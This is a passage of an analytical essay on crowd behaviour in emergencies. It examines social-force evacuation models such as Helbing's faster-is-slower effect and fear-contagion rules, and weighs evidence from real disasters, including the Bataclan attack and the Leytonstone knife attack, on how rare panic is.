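Rules, affiliation and shared identity help to explain why frightened people wait for each other, but an engineer can't use them to calculate how many people per second will get through a narrow door with a frightened crowd behind it. Researchers can't put a real crowd in mortal danger to measure this flow. They have run many evacuations with volunteers, but Zablotsky, Kuperman and Bouzat (2024), in *Pedestrian evacuations with imitation of cooperative behavior*, point out that such experiments are difficult and risky, and regard mathematical models as crucial for that reason.

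Modellers also want simulated crowds that can come to harm. Lygizou, Zervas and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which everyone noticed a fire at once, knew every exit and felt no fear. About 98 per cent escaped, and no one fell or was trampled. An architect could not use such a model to find out which of two stadium designs is more likely to cause a crush.

The jams in Mintz's bottle formed without panic, so simulated people don't have to panic to form a jam either. For any model of a frightened crowd, it therefore matters which of the dangerous results depend on an assumption about fear.

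### The escape-panic model

The best-known model of this kind dates from 2000, when the physicists Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, treated people as particles that push each other. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, counted nearly 3,000 papers that cite the 2000 paper. Engineers also use software based on its underlying approach, the "social force" model. Wang (2016), in *Understanding Social-Force Model in Psychological Principles of Collective Behavior*, names MassMotion and FDS+Evac among the simulators that use or extend it.

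Each simulated person has a desired velocity, meaning the speed and direction she would choose if nobody were in the way. Her motion follows from

m × dv/dt = m × (v⁰e − v) / τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

where m is her mass, v is her actual velocity, v⁰ is her desired speed, e is her desired direction and τ is roughly how long she takes to adjust. The left side is mass times acceleration, as in Newton's second law. The first term on the right draws her actual velocity towards the one she wants. Helbing and colleagues set m at 80 kilograms, to represent an average football fan, and τ at half a second.

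People also like to keep their distance, which the model represents as a repulsive force of

A × exp[(r − d) / B]

where d is the distance between the centres of two people and r is the distance at which their bodies touch. A is 2,000 newtons and B is 8 centimetres, so the force is 2,000 newtons at the moment of contact and a little over a third of that across a gap of 8 centimetres. Once bodies touch, two physical forces join in. One resists compression, and the other is friction, which makes it hard for people to slide past each other.

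In a jam, desired speed determines how hard people push. A person who can't move has an actual velocity of zero, so the first term becomes a forward push of m × v⁰ / τ. That is 160 newtons if she wants to walk at 1 metre per second and 800 newtons if she wants to run at 5. If people stand in single file behind someone stuck in a doorway, their pushes add up along the line, and the person at the front and the one behind her touch when the total reaches 2,000 newtons. This takes 13 people who want to walk at 1 metre per second, but only three who want to run at 5. Raising the desired speed of people in a packed doorway therefore makes them press harder on whoever is in front, and friction starts sooner.

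### Faster is slower

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door 1 metre wide. They varied the desired speed, which is how fast each person tries to move. As they raised it to about 1.5 metres per second, the room emptied sooner. Above that speed the room took longer to empty, because people wedged into arches across the doorway and got out in bunches each time an arch broke. At desired speeds above about 5 metres per second, the pressure injured some of the simulated people, who then stood in the way of the rest.

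Helbing and colleagues called this the "faster-is-slower effect". It needs a bottleneck and strong friction between bodies, and it is weaker at wider exits. A mechanism like this could justify the assumption about the invented hall that pushing halves the flow through the doors.

The slowdown begins near the top of the range of observed speeds. Helbing and colleagues took the speeds at which people leave rooms from earlier engineering work. These were about 0.6 metres per second when relaxed, 1 in normal conditions and up to about 1.5 when nervous. People can run much faster than this across open ground, but that is little evidence of how hard a crowd pushes at a door. Helbing and colleagues fitted the repulsive force to ordinary flows through doors, and wrote that they could not find suitable data on escape panics to test the model quantitatively.

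Later experiments have given mixed results, according to Haghani and Ronchi. In one, the experimenters told volunteers to leave forcefully but without aggression, and the flow through the exit was significantly higher than when people left calmly and patiently. Haghani and Ronchi suggest that ordinary pushing may always fall in the range where more effort empties the room sooner. Some experiments have supported another well-known result of the model, that a column placed off-centre in front of an exit can improve the flow, and others have contradicted it.

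These experiments don't rule out a slowdown at the highest pressures, because experimenters can't ask volunteers to push until someone gets hurt. But they count against general advice to move slowly. Haghani and Ronchi note that a crowd's flow peaks at an intermediate density, not when everyone moves slowly. It seems safer to treat the slowdown as a possible result of violent pushing, and to ask separately how likely such pushing is.

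### Impatience and copying

In the simulation of the 200 people, everyone's desired speed stayed fixed. Helbing and colleagues also suggested a rule by which delay makes people pushy:

v⁰(t) = (1 − p) × v⁰(0) + p × v_max

p = 1 − average speed / desired speed

Here v⁰(0) is the desired speed at the start, v_max is the highest it can reach, and p measures impatience. Suppose a man wants to walk at 1 metre per second, has averaged a quarter of that, and has a maximum desired speed of 5. His impatience is 0.75, so his desired speed rises to 4 metres per second and the force he pushes with rises from 160 newtons to 640. If the extra force helps to clog the door, average speeds fall and everyone becomes more impatient.

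Helbing and colleagues thought this feedback could start a panic for no apparent reason, for example when people walking the other way hold up a crowd. They recommended wide exits and keeping opposing streams apart. This is good advice even if the rule is wrong, because people walking against a crowd block it regardless of how anyone feels. The rule does not include fear, and it would also fit commuters who are late for a train. Helbing and colleagues offered it as one way to describe impatience, and did not derive it from measurements of how people push after a delay.

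A further rule covers herding, which here means following the movement of others in place of one's own judgement:

e = (1 − h) × own direction + h × average direction of neighbours

The model then rescales the result so that only its direction counts. A person with h at 0 ignores her neighbours, and one with h at 1 goes where they go. If she would have gone north and her neighbours are going east, she goes north-east when h is 0.5. Helbing and colleagues write p for the weight h too.

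Helbing and colleagues tried this rule on 90 simulated people in a smoke-filled room with two doors. People could find a door only within 2 metres of it, but could respond to neighbours up to 5 metres away. When everyone searched alone, they found the doors only by chance. When everyone copied, the crowd tended to jam at one door and leave the other almost unused. The number who escaped within 30 seconds was highest when h was in between, because a few independent searchers found the doors and others followed them.

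Helbing and colleagues described h as the degree of panic, but the name is awkward because a moderate h saves lives in their own simulations. Someone in thick smoke who follows a stranger may be making sensible use of the only information she has.

### What follows from bodies and what follows from psychology

The table separates what the main results require of the space from what they require of the people in it.

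| Result | Physical cause | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|
| A jam at a door | More people arrive than the door lets through | Many want to leave at about the same time |
| Dangerous pressure | Pushes add up through a packed crowd | People at the back keep pressing forward |
| Slower flow as desired speed rises | Friction holds bodies together in a narrow exit | People push very hard |
| Pushing that worsens with delay | A queue that moves slowly | Delay raises the speed people want |
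| One door crowded and another unused | Doors that people cannot see | People copy their neighbours' direction |

Jams require the fewest psychological assumptions to model. In *Evacuation Dynamics*, Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008) explain jams by the fact that two people can't occupy the same space, and say that the details of how each person moves matter little. The shape of a space can also cause delay by itself. When Helbing and colleagues widened the middle of a simulated corridor, people moved about 20 per cent less efficiently because they spread out and then had to squeeze back in.

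Dense crowds can kill without anyone panicking. Schadschneider and colleagues cite the crowd researcher John Fruin, who reported that at about seven people per square metre, shock waves can lift people off their feet and throw them 3 metres. They add that several disasters happened because a route was too small for the number of people using it, and they would rather replace the word "panic" with "crowd disaster". They agree with Mintz that competing for a way out is not necessarily irrational.

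Even the physical side of these models is uncertain. Schadschneider and colleagues compared planning guidelines and measurements for level walkways, and found that the maximum flow ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second for each metre of width. A crowd that took 300 seconds to pass at the lower rate would take 200 at the higher one. The density at which movement stops ranged from 3.8 to 10 people per square metre. An engineer who considers only panic could miss an error of similar size in the basic flow rate.

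Wang offers a different psychological interpretation of the same equations. He defines panic as a sudden terror that prevents reasoning, and finds nothing in the equation of motion that represents it. He interprets the gap between desired and actual velocity as stress, particularly time pressure, the feeling of having too little time for what one needs to do. He links "faster is slower" to the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that moderate stress improves performance while too much impairs it. *Social Force in Pedestrian Crowd* (2021) makes the same case and adds the stress people feel when others stand closer than they would like.

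Wang's reading describes the equation better than "panic" does, since a calm person with a train to catch also wants to move faster than the queue, but it doesn't change any of the results. The comparison with the Yerkes–Dodson law is also loose, because that law concerns how well people perform under stress. In the simulation, everyone still heads for the door as competently as before, and the flow drops because their bodies rub together.

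Helbing's later position is closer to Wang's than the title of the 2000 paper suggests. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) lists three assumptions for simulating "panic": more random movement, a much higher desired speed, and herding when people don't know what to do. It denies that the simulations assume asocial behaviour, though it says people in emergencies are sometimes asocial. Still, the simulated people in the 2000 model only repel each other, so a mother and her child drift apart like any two strangers. Later modellers have often added an attractive force between members of a group, according to *A Social Force Model of the Evacuation from a Big Box Store* (2026).

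### Fear that spreads like an infection

The paper on the store model also describes simulations that treat panic as a contagion, in which people "infect" those they communicate with. Modellers often give each person a level of panic and raise the person's desired speed in proportion to it. This revives Le Bon's idea that feelings spread through a crowd, in a form a computer can calculate.

A recent and elaborate example, the model by Lygizou and colleagues, extends an earlier simulator called ESCAPES, in which each person takes on the highest level of fear among those nearby. In the new version, fear runs from 0 to 1 and can come from seeing the fire, not knowing a way out, or making no progress towards an exit. The strongest source sets the level. Fear can fall only through the calming effect of staff or a recovery period after prolonged panic.

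Fear then spreads when people meet. If someone meets a more frightened neighbour, her fear changes to

own fear + n × (neighbour's fear − own fear)

where n is her neuroticism, a personality trait that also runs from 0 to 1. Suppose her fear is 0.2 and she keeps meeting a neighbour whose fear stays at 0.9. If n is 0.5, her fear rises to 0.55 at the first meeting and 0.725 at the second. If n is 0.1, it takes 12 meetings to pass 0.7.

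In the model, panic begins at 0.7. A person above that level who is too close to the fire stops planning a route and runs straight away from the flames. Panicking people also move erratically, may fail to notice an exit in plain view, and are worse at avoiding collisions. Hard collisions can knock people down, and trampling does more damage when those nearby are panicking.

Lygizou and colleagues compared crowds of 30 with and without these fear rules, running each version 30 times in the same small building. Injuries, falls and tramplings occurred only in the version with fear, where fewer people escaped. They conclude that fear is a fundamental driver of evacuation outcomes.

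This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The rules already made frightened people lose control, collide and fall, so the simulation could hardly have produced a different result. The result usefully shows that the rules work together as intended, but it is not evidence that real fear has these effects.

The model's numerical values are also assumptions. Lygizou and colleagues did not fit the panic threshold to real evacuations, and they leave calibration, including against video, to future work. They describe their results as qualitative and say that other values could change the rates of escape and injury. In one comparison, just over 30 per cent of the fearful crowd escaped, compared with 98 per cent of the fearless crowd. But the fearful crowd also knew less about the exits and learned of the fire later, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fear alone. They acknowledge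 that extreme panic is rare and that their simulated people, who can catch fear from someone who has fallen, never help strangers.

In a model by Zablotsky and colleagues, cooperation spreads from person to person. Competitive people want to move at 3 metres per second, but when one comes within a metre of a trained, patient person, he adopts her lower desired speed until they separate. Adding a few patient people to a crowd could make the whole evacuation faster, even though there were more people to get out. The benefit was clearest in long spaces such as corridors.

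Patience helps in this simulation because of the same clogging that slows a crowd when people try to move faster, so the experiments on forceful but non-aggressive crowds raise doubts about this benefit too. Zablotsky and colleagues also assume that selfishness spreads naturally and explosively while calm requires training. But survivors whom Drury and colleagues interviewed described a good deal of help from strangers, apparently without training. With so little data, the modelers' choice of what spreads largely determines whether a simulated crowd calms down or turns violent.

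### Whether people follow the crowd

Herding rules are easier to test than panic thresholds, because researchers can put people in a building and watch which way they go. Haghani and Ronchi conclude from such experiments that people influence each other but don't copy blindly. How much they copy depends on the size of the crowd, how well they know the place and how urgent the situation seems, and they also weigh things other than what their neighbours do. Someone who can see two doors has a reason to avoid the busier one, but in smoke she may have nothing to go on except the people around her.

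People also care whom they follow. In *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations*, Templeton, Xi and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which people in a maze were more likely to take the same route as others if they believed the others were in their own group. A model that gives everyone in a crowd the same value of h leaves this out.

Some of the best evidence for copying under real danger comes from surveillance footage of an explosion in an underground train carriage. According to Lygizou and colleagues, the psychologists Richard Philpot and Mark Levine found that people were more likely to run if those next to them were running, while distance from the explosion made no clear difference. Most people left by the exit furthest from the explosion, perhaps because they followed the first to move. This behaviour looks like contagion, but people may instead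 have taken their neighbours' running as a warning, as Smelser thought the soldiers did. The footage can't show which explanation is right. It did show more people giving way and protecting others than competing.

How a model treats a clear announcement depends on why people in the model copy each other. If they copy because they lack information, telling them where the exits are should make them copy less. If fear spreads between people who are close together, the announcement would also have to calm them. Copying can help when people copy the decision to leave, because it shortens the pre-movement time, but it can harm when they all copy the choice of door, because they may overload it.

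### How often modellers assume panic

The 2000 paper changed the field's vocabulary as well as its mathematics. Haghani and Ronchi counted 37 uses of "panic" and 10 of "herding" in it, and reported that earlier studies of crowds and evacuations rarely used either word. Haghani and four colleagues had already called panic, irrationality and herding "three ambiguous terms" in the title of a 2019 review.

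Haghani and Ronchi also checked the sources the paper cited for its picture of panic. One was an article called *The myth of panic*. Another was Norris Johnson's study of the deaths before a 1979 concert by The Who, which found that panic had not caused them. Citing these two in support of that picture was a serious error. Haghani and Ronchi's objection to the citation of a 1957 article by Quarantelli is weaker, because they could not find the article and judged its contents from a paper he wrote in 2001. Quarantelli had described panic flight as "nonrational" in 1954, so his early work may have been closer to the physicists' picture than his later work was.

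It is harder to say how many models assume panic, because Aguirre's count shows only that about a quarter of publications on simulating building evacuations mention it. Templeton and colleagues give a better idea of what the models contain. They searched for agent-based models (which simulate each person separately) published between 2010 and August 2022, and examined 70 articles about social behaviour or communication in evacuations.

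Only six of the 70 articles modelled emotions spreading from person to person, and in those the emotion was mostly panic. Eight modelled people competing for the same space, and 16 modelled people following others. The most common social behaviour, in 20 articles, was merely avoiding collisions. Four let existing relationships influence people's decisions. These shares can't represent the whole field, because Templeton and colleagues looked for models with social behaviour and acknowledge that they missed some relevant work, including a model of people helping each other. Even so, the most common fault in these models seems to be that people have no ties to each other, rather than that they panic.

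A model that leaves out social ties may underestimate how long it takes everyone to get out, because nobody in it goes back for a child. This error is easy to overlook, since nobody pushes and the simulated crowd looks calm. Removing panic from such a model would not correct the error.

Templeton and colleagues advise modellers to make panic very rare, to make helping much more common than competition, and to let how much people influence each other depend partly on whether they belong to the same group. This is good advice for the average emergency. But if the entrapment theory is right, models should make panic more likely when people believe they are running out of ways to escape, although nobody yet has the data to say how much more likely.

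## What studies of real emergencies found

The advice to model panic as very rare and helping as common draws on decades of research into what people did in particular raids, fires, attacks and false alarms. Researchers first used archives and surveys, then long interviews with survivors, and more recently security camera video. Modellers most want to know how often people pushed, ran or helped, and how that changed as the exits closed. Some of these studies come close to answering that, but others offer only an experienced researcher's judgement.

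### Air raids, disasters and building fires

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the oldest large body of evidence, found that people generally stayed calm. The one exception was the flight from the Tokyo firestorm. The entrapment theory would predict this exception, since a firestorm can close the streets around people while they are still trying to leave. Clarke's summary of the survey gives no figures, so modelers could not use it to set the chance of panic.

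In 1943, 173 people died in a crush at Bethnal Green underground station, which Londoners used as an air-raid shelter. Commentators have since treated it as a standard example of a stampede and cited it as proof that a false alarm can make a crowd lose control. Drury and a large team re-examined the witness statements for *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats*, a University of Sussex guide for emergency planners. They concluded that people had realistic grounds to fear German bombs, that social ties and norms still shaped how they fled, and that the evidence linking their flight to the fatal collapse of the crowd is weak at best. The last conclusion matters most, because people with a realistic fear can still flee in panic and trample others. If their running did not cause the collapse, however, the number of deaths is not evidence that they panicked.

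The Disaster Research Center has studied far more events. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) reports that the center studied more than 500 and found panic to be of very little practical or operational importance, but it doesn't give the number of events that involved panic. The finding is also a judgement about consequences, and it would hardly change if a dozen people trampled each other at the edge of a flood. An emergency manager can reasonably treat panic as a low priority after an earthquake, but an engineer can conclude much less about a single crowded staircase.

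Official reports are poor evidence of panic, because officials use the word loosely. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, a fire department official described "absolute unrestrained panic" inside for the first hour or more. But the official, whom Auf der Heide quotes, was complaining that it was hard to keep people out because the building had so many entrances.

Building fires are closer to the problem engineers face. Auf der Heide summarises a study by P. G. Wood, who used interviews and questionnaires to survey more than 2,000 people who had been in 952 fires. They mostly tried to get themselves or others out, fight the fire, or warn people and call the fire brigade. About 5 per cent did something that increased their risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour.

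Slightly more than half of the fires in Wood's survey were in houses, and only 7 per cent were in shops. The survey covered two thousand people in 952 fires, little more than two per fire. It is good evidence about households and small workplaces, but it could rarely have recorded a crush, because most of the fires probably had no crowd.

David Canter and colleagues interviewed 198 people, some of them firefighters, about 28 fires in houses, hospitals and other shared buildings. They too found people warning, phoning and rescuing. People who wasted time or did something dangerous were usually trying to make sense of uncertain information while the fire grew. The 41 people from 14 house fires in this study appear to be the same sample that Sime used in his thesis, so the two studies are probably not independent confirmations.

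### Mass flight that surveys did not find

According to Auf der Heide, 70 to 80 per cent of the people on Galveston Island stayed when Hurricane Carla approached the Texas coast in 1961, although most knew that the storm would cut them off. Those who left did so calmly, but several newspapers announced that more than 100,000 people were fleeing "in near panic".

The 1938 radio play about Martians is the best-known case of this kind, and Mawson and Quarantelli disagree about how many listeners believed it. Mawson's figure of 28 per cent comes from the estimates of Cantril's group at Princeton, which Time reported in *Anatomy of a Panic*. The group estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million (28 per cent) took it for news and 1.2 million (20 per cent) were frightened.

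Quarantelli attributes his 12 per cent figure to unnamed analysts of Cantril's data. The figure may come from a larger estimate of the audience. Prologue Magazine, from the US National Archives, puts the audience at nine to twelve million, and 1.2 million frightened people out of ten million would be 12 per cent. But that would be the share who were frightened, and 28 per cent is the better-supported figure for the share who believed the story.

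Both estimates of the audience may be too high. A telephone survey of 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast found that only about 2 per cent had tuned in, according to the Library of Congress (2016). In a country of about 130 million people, this suggests fewer than 3 million listeners, if households with telephones were typical. CBS, which carried the play, commissioned interviews with 920 listeners in the following week, according to Broadcasting (1940). Of these, 42 per cent had tuned in late. The latecomers strongly tended to take the play for news, and missing an announcement explains this more simply than hysteria does.

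Neither percentage measures how many of the believers fled in panic. The publisher of Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) says that several thousand people ran into the streets, drove away or called the police for advice. Even if that means 6,000 people, they would be one in a thousand listeners by the Princeton estimate, and the count includes people who called the police rather than fled.

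Cantril's interviews can't provide a better number. His team spoke to 135 people, 100 of whom they already knew had been upset, according to the history website Brewminate. This was a sensible way to find out why people were frightened, but not how many were. The team also analysed newspaper reports, according to Dartmouth's account of the study, and took the book's stories of wild flight from them.

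Textbooks cite *The Invasion from Mars* as a record of a mass panic that radio caused, but this reputation doesn't seem to match the book's contents. In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, Pooley and Socolow (2013) find that the book gives a far more careful account of how the broadcast influenced people. They also trace how the Princeton Radio Research Project produced it, under the working title "Mass Hysteria Study", on a rushed schedule and during a bitter dispute over credit.

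A 1970s Swedish broadcast about a leak at the Barsebäck nuclear power station allowed a cleaner test, because Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed the public systematically. According to Quarantelli, other stations were reporting widespread panic within an hour, and newspapers later described people fleeing. The survey found nobody who had fled, and fewer than 1 per cent of the audience had done anything in response. Rosengren's team concluded that the media had invented the panic almost entirely.

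The survey is strong evidence that the newspapers were wrong, but weaker evidence about how people act when they are convinced that they are in danger. None of the 1,089 people surveyed fled. When no one in a random sample of n people has done something, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For the whole sample that is 0.3 per cent, which rules out a mass flight. But only people who believed the bulletin had any reason to flee, and they made up less than a tenth of the audience, or at most 108 people in the sample. The share of them who fled could still be nearly 3 per cent.

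Crowds sometimes flee when there is no danger. Drury's team at the University of Sussex reviewed false alarms in Great Britain between 2010 and 2019, most of them linked to fear of terrorism, and also used interviews, video and virtual reality experiments. Even when some people fled, others ignored the supposed threat, walked away or hid, often in shops whose staff took them in. People commonly informed and comforted each other. Pushing and trampling occurred only briefly and in restricted situations, and the records show relatively few injuries. A much worse case occurred in Turin in 2017, where three people died.

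In these flights, people usually discounted the first sign of trouble and ran only after several things suggested danger, such as a recent attack, an alarming message and other people running. They relied most on others' behaviour when the situation was ambiguous and when they saw those others as part of their own group. This supports Smelser's idea that people treat a running neighbour as a warning.

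Drury's team also found less unity than the shared identity account might suggest. During the false alarm on Oxford Street in London in November 2017, there was camaraderie only in pockets. They suggest that people scattered over a long shopping street, with no common point of reference, had little sense of a common fate. This explanation suits their theory, but it also gives modellers a reason not to treat all crowds of the same size alike. A crowd in one hall may become a group faster than one spread over a shopping district.

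### What survivors described

British newspapers reported the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club under headlines such as "Panic Kills 300", a figure nearly double the true number of deaths. Investigators from the National Fire Protection Association, an American body that writes fire codes, did not find widespread panic. Some of the people they interviewed spoke of "panicky behavior" but did not say what anyone had done, and the actions that witnesses did describe were not panic.

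The club had not trained its staff for a fire, but Auf der Heide reports that they looked for the source of the smoke, tried extinguishers, called the fire department and led guests out, and that some went back into the burning building for others. In a survey of survivors, 76 per cent of the guests said that staff had helped them out. Witnesses recalled little shoving, and one described it as "a constructive shove", meant to hurry people along. Auf der Heide also says that guests stayed orderly in thick, choking smoke, a calmer account than Clarke's, which describes pushing in the Cabaret Room.

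The two accounts may describe different moments or different parts of the club, but they agree on the more important point that people did not trample each other to death. The Cabaret Room held three times as many people as its exits could handle, and most of the dead collapsed in the smoke before they could get out. The figure of 76 per cent may be too high, because guests whom nobody helped were probably less likely to survive and answer a survey. Even so, such a high figure would be unlikely if everyone had looked after only themselves.

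Norris Johnson studied this fire and the 1979 crush before a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, which killed 11 people. By Quarantelli's account, Johnson found that the great majority of people in both did not compete ruthlessly, that cooperation predominated, and that strong emotions did not lead people to act against their own interests. Quarantelli gives no numbers with this summary, so "great majority" could mean anything from two thirds to nearly everyone.

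The two disasters also test different claims. The guests at Beverly Hills were escaping a fire, so panic flight was at least possible, whereas the crowd in Cincinnati was trying to get into a concert and had nothing to flee from. The Cincinnati deaths show how a dense crowd can kill people while most of its members behave decently. This agrees with the physics of packed crowds but helps little in estimating how people respond to terror.

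Survivors often say there was panic even when the events they describe include none. The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed 40 victims of the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and some of them spoke of panic. Yet one passenger told him that when the loudspeaker announced poison gas, people stood up, left the train and walked a little faster than normal, without pushing. A woman who recognised the symptoms of sarin in herself felt extremely calm and helped two other victims to the station office. Most passengers probably didn't know how much danger they were in, and the one who described the evacuation went on to work. The woman's account is better evidence that people can stay calm in danger, because she had recognised her symptoms, though she is only one person.

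Drury has also studied survivors of the 2005 London Underground bombings. In *Spontaneous public response to a marauding knife attack on the London underground*, Au-Yeung, Philpot and colleagues (2023) cite research on those bombings as evidence against the image of crowds as irrational and apathetic, but they don't report how many survivors helped or pushed.

The interviews with survivors of the Bataclan attack are much more detailed. On 13 November 2015, three gunmen entered the Paris concert hall, where about 1,500 people were listening to a rock band, and killed 90 of them. For *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting* (2021), Dezecache, Martin and colleagues interviewed 32 survivors who had answered a notice from two victims' associations. Each interview lasted about an hour and three quarters. From the recordings, the researchers listed every episode in which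 one person's act affected another, 426 in all.

They classed 290 episodes as supportive, 121 as unsupportive and 15 as neither. The table shows the kinds of act in each class.

| Class | Kind of act | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Physical help | 129 | Tying a tourniquet, or lifting someone towards the roof |
| Supportive | Information | 74 | Telling people to run while a gunman reloaded |
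| Supportive | Comfort | 72 | Holding a stranger's hand |
| Supportive | Setting up a rule | 15 | Voting on who should talk to the police |
| Unsupportive | Force | 69 | Pushing or trampling on the way to an exit |
| Unsupportive | Neglect | 29 | Ignoring a wounded person's call for help |
| Unsupportive | Commands | 23 | Ordering the wounded to be quiet |

All 32 people described supportive acts, and 31 described unsupportive ones. Supportive acts were reported more than twice as often, but Dezecache and colleagues warn against treating this as the true ratio, since people may recall or report the two at different rates.

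Some of the unsupportive acts closely fit the definition of panic flight. One woman said she let go of her husband's hand, ran without looking back and stepped on bodies because she saw no other way. Other acts fit it poorly, because the researchers counted force whether or not it was intentional, as well as orders that made people move faster and may have saved lives. A man with a ten-year-old child threatened to kill the people behind a locked door if they didn't open it. His threat was competitive, but he was also trying to save someone besides himself.

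In one dressing room, survivors voted on who would talk to the police and whether to open the door and windows. Some contested the majority's decisions but apparently respected them. These votes and the other improvised rules are some of the best evidence for Turner and Killian's emergent norm theory. People had time to agree on such rules because a wall separated them from the gunmen, which fits the suggestion that new rules take more than a few seconds to form.

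Dezecache and colleagues also tested whether helping was related to physical conditions. For each episode, they recorded whether the people involved were under fire and whether they could physically get to an exit. The odds that a reported act was supportive (the chance that it was divided by the chance that it was not) were about 0.61 times as high when people could escape as when they could not, and about 0.66 times as high when they were under fire as when they were not. So if an act had a 75 per cent chance of being supportive when people could not escape, it would have a 65 per cent chance when they could.

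These effects are moderate and uncertain. The plausible odds ratios for being under fire run from about 0.4 to just over 1, where 1 means no effect. The result for escape was stronger in episodes in which the interviewees themselves had acted. Their odds of helping when they could get out were about a third of the odds when they could not. In those episodes, the odds of helping were also about 40 per cent higher for each step up a five-point scale of closeness to the rest of the crowd, although Dezecache and colleagues note that helping may have produced the closeness. The best-fitting model did not include the number of friends people had come with, so the study gives little support to the affiliation account.

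The entrapment theory predicts panic only while exits are closing, not once they have closed, so it is compatible with the finding of more help among people who could not escape. At the Bataclan, the people who might have gained by pushing were those who could still reach an exit. Dezecache and colleagues mention a similar pattern in the wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, where other researchers found competitive behaviour close to the lifeboats.

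Part of the result may also be due to opportunity, since two people who spend an hour behind a barricaded door have far more chances to comfort each other than two people sprinting for the street. The researchers also coded escape only as possible or impossible, so they could not pick out the moments when an exit was about to close, which matter most to a planner.

The interviewees' motives were mixed. They gave the support themselves in 123 of the supportive episodes, and the researchers judged 65 of these acts to be altruistic, 50 to benefit both sides and 8 to be self-interested. Someone might stroke a crying stranger's hair out of pity, or to keep her quiet so that the gunmen would not hear. An observer would record the same act in either case, so helpful behaviour alone is not enough to infer that people felt united.

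### What cameras recorded

Video does not rely on survivors' memories, and it includes people who would never answer a notice from a victims' association. In *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, Philpot and Levine (2022) studied footage of 40 people who were in an underground train carriage when a small explosion started a fire. The passengers' first actions varied widely, though they tended to run if those next to them were running. Antisocial behaviour was rare.

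Philpot and Levine argue elsewhere that footage lets researchers test the assumptions behind emergency plans, as their own study shows. Passengers in this carriage reacted differently from the start, so a model in which everyone reacts to an explosion in the same way would be wrong about them. The film is a less decisive test of the entrapment theory, because the explosion was small and the 40 people were all in one carriage, so they count as a single event. If the nearest door had jammed, all of them might have behaved differently.

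Au-Yeung and colleagues studied a longer event in a larger space. On 5 December 2015, a man with a knife attacked a passenger in the ticket hall of Leytonstone station in east London. The researchers obtained silent footage from 27 cameras and synchronised the footage from 23 of them by matching the positions of people who appeared in more than one view. They then tracked everyone in view for about 15 minutes, from two minutes before the attacker's train arrived until police had handcuffed him.

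The first people to respond moved towards the danger. Four passengers had come down the stairs behind the attacker: a couple in their thirties, a middle-aged man and a woman in her seventies. One pushed him away from his victim, the older woman raised an open hand as if to calm him, and another passenger stepped in front of her to shield her. Beyond the ticket barrier, dozens of people stood and watched. Most of them ran only when the attacker began to cut the victim's neck and, according to reports of his trial, loudly threatened to spill his blood. Even then, at least seven stayed, and some of them blocked people who were walking in from the street, unaware of the attack.

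When the attacker left the building, several passengers returned to the victim. One held a jumper against the wound. The middle-aged man, who had retreated to the platform during the attack, spoke to people getting off the next train and came down with one who took over the first aid. New passengers began passing through the barriers almost as usual. The attacker then came back and lunged at two more people, and the crowd fled again, some up the stairs and back onto a train. One man stood in the attacker's way and kept him occupied for about a minute. Later, after a police officer's stun gun failed, the same man used his rucksack to block the knife.

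Au-Yeung and colleagues grouped such acts into eight kinds and listed who had done each. Fourteen people passed on information and 14 steered others away from danger. Six gave first aid, four confronted the attacker physically and four tried to calm him. The other three kinds were watching for risks, fetching help and filming. Many people did several kinds of act, and about 25 members of the public did nearly all of them.

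None of the eight kinds covers pushing or abandoning someone. For close study, the researchers chose people who had stayed in the station and seemed to be doing something purposeful, so the list can't be used to estimate the ratio of helpful to selfish acts. Their chronology is more useful for that question because they tracked everyone at least once. It describes several episodes of people fleeing quickly, but no trampling or fights over an exit.

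The people watching in the ticket hall waited at first, ran when the attack became much worse, and came back when the danger seemed to have passed. They were responding to what they could see, whereas the popular view predicts that fear would have swept through the hall as soon as the violence began. Conditions also made it easier to stay calm. Few of those who ran can have thought that their way out was closing, because the tunnel outside the ticket hall led to two exits, the platforms were up a flight of stairs, and one man with a short knife could threaten only the people near him.

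Au-Yeung and colleagues had wondered whether people would help less in a knife attack than in other emergencies. They cite Philpot, Levine and Drury's review of 483 studies, which found that behaviour varied a great deal but that attempts to help were the most common kind. The review mixes real emergencies with artificial ones, in which people lose very little by helping, so its ranking probably applies better to ordinary evacuations than to the last seconds at a blocked door.

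The table lists the main studies. Their figures can't be added up or ranked, because the researchers counted different things, such as events, people or remembered episodes.

| Study | Sample | Method | Cooperative acts | Competitive acts or flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster Research Center | More than 500 events | Field studies | No count | Panic of very little practical importance; no count |
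| Wood's building fires | More than 2,000 people, 952 fires | Interviews and questionnaires | Many warned others or helped them leave | No evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour |
| Martian broadcast, 1938 | 135 people, 100 of them known to be upset | Interviews and newspaper reports | No count | Several thousand listeners ran out, drove off or called the police |
| Barsebäck broadcast | 1,089 people | Survey | No count | Nobody fled |
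| Beverly Hills fire, 1977 | Survivors; number not stated | Survey and fire investigation | Staff helped 76% of guests out | Little shoving; no evidence of fatal trampling |
| Cincinnati crush, 1979 | People in the crowd; number not stated | Johnson's case study | Cooperation predominated | The great majority did not compete ruthlessly |
| Bataclan attack, 2015 | 32 survivors, 426 episodes | Interviews | 290 episodes | 121 episodes, 69 of them involving force |
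| Train explosion | 40 passengers | Video | More common than antisocial acts | Rare |
| Leytonstone knife attack, 2015 | Everyone in view of 27 cameras | Video | Eight kinds of act by about 25 people | Several rapid flights; no trampling described |

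## How far the evidence supports the word "rare"

Few of the researchers who call panic rare have estimated how often it occurs. They would need to count both the panics and the occasions on which a panic could have happened, and they disagree about both. Aguirre accepts that panic flight rarely occurs in disasters, but concedes that the field has no agreed way to measure it and too few rigorous comparative studies.

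### Rare among what

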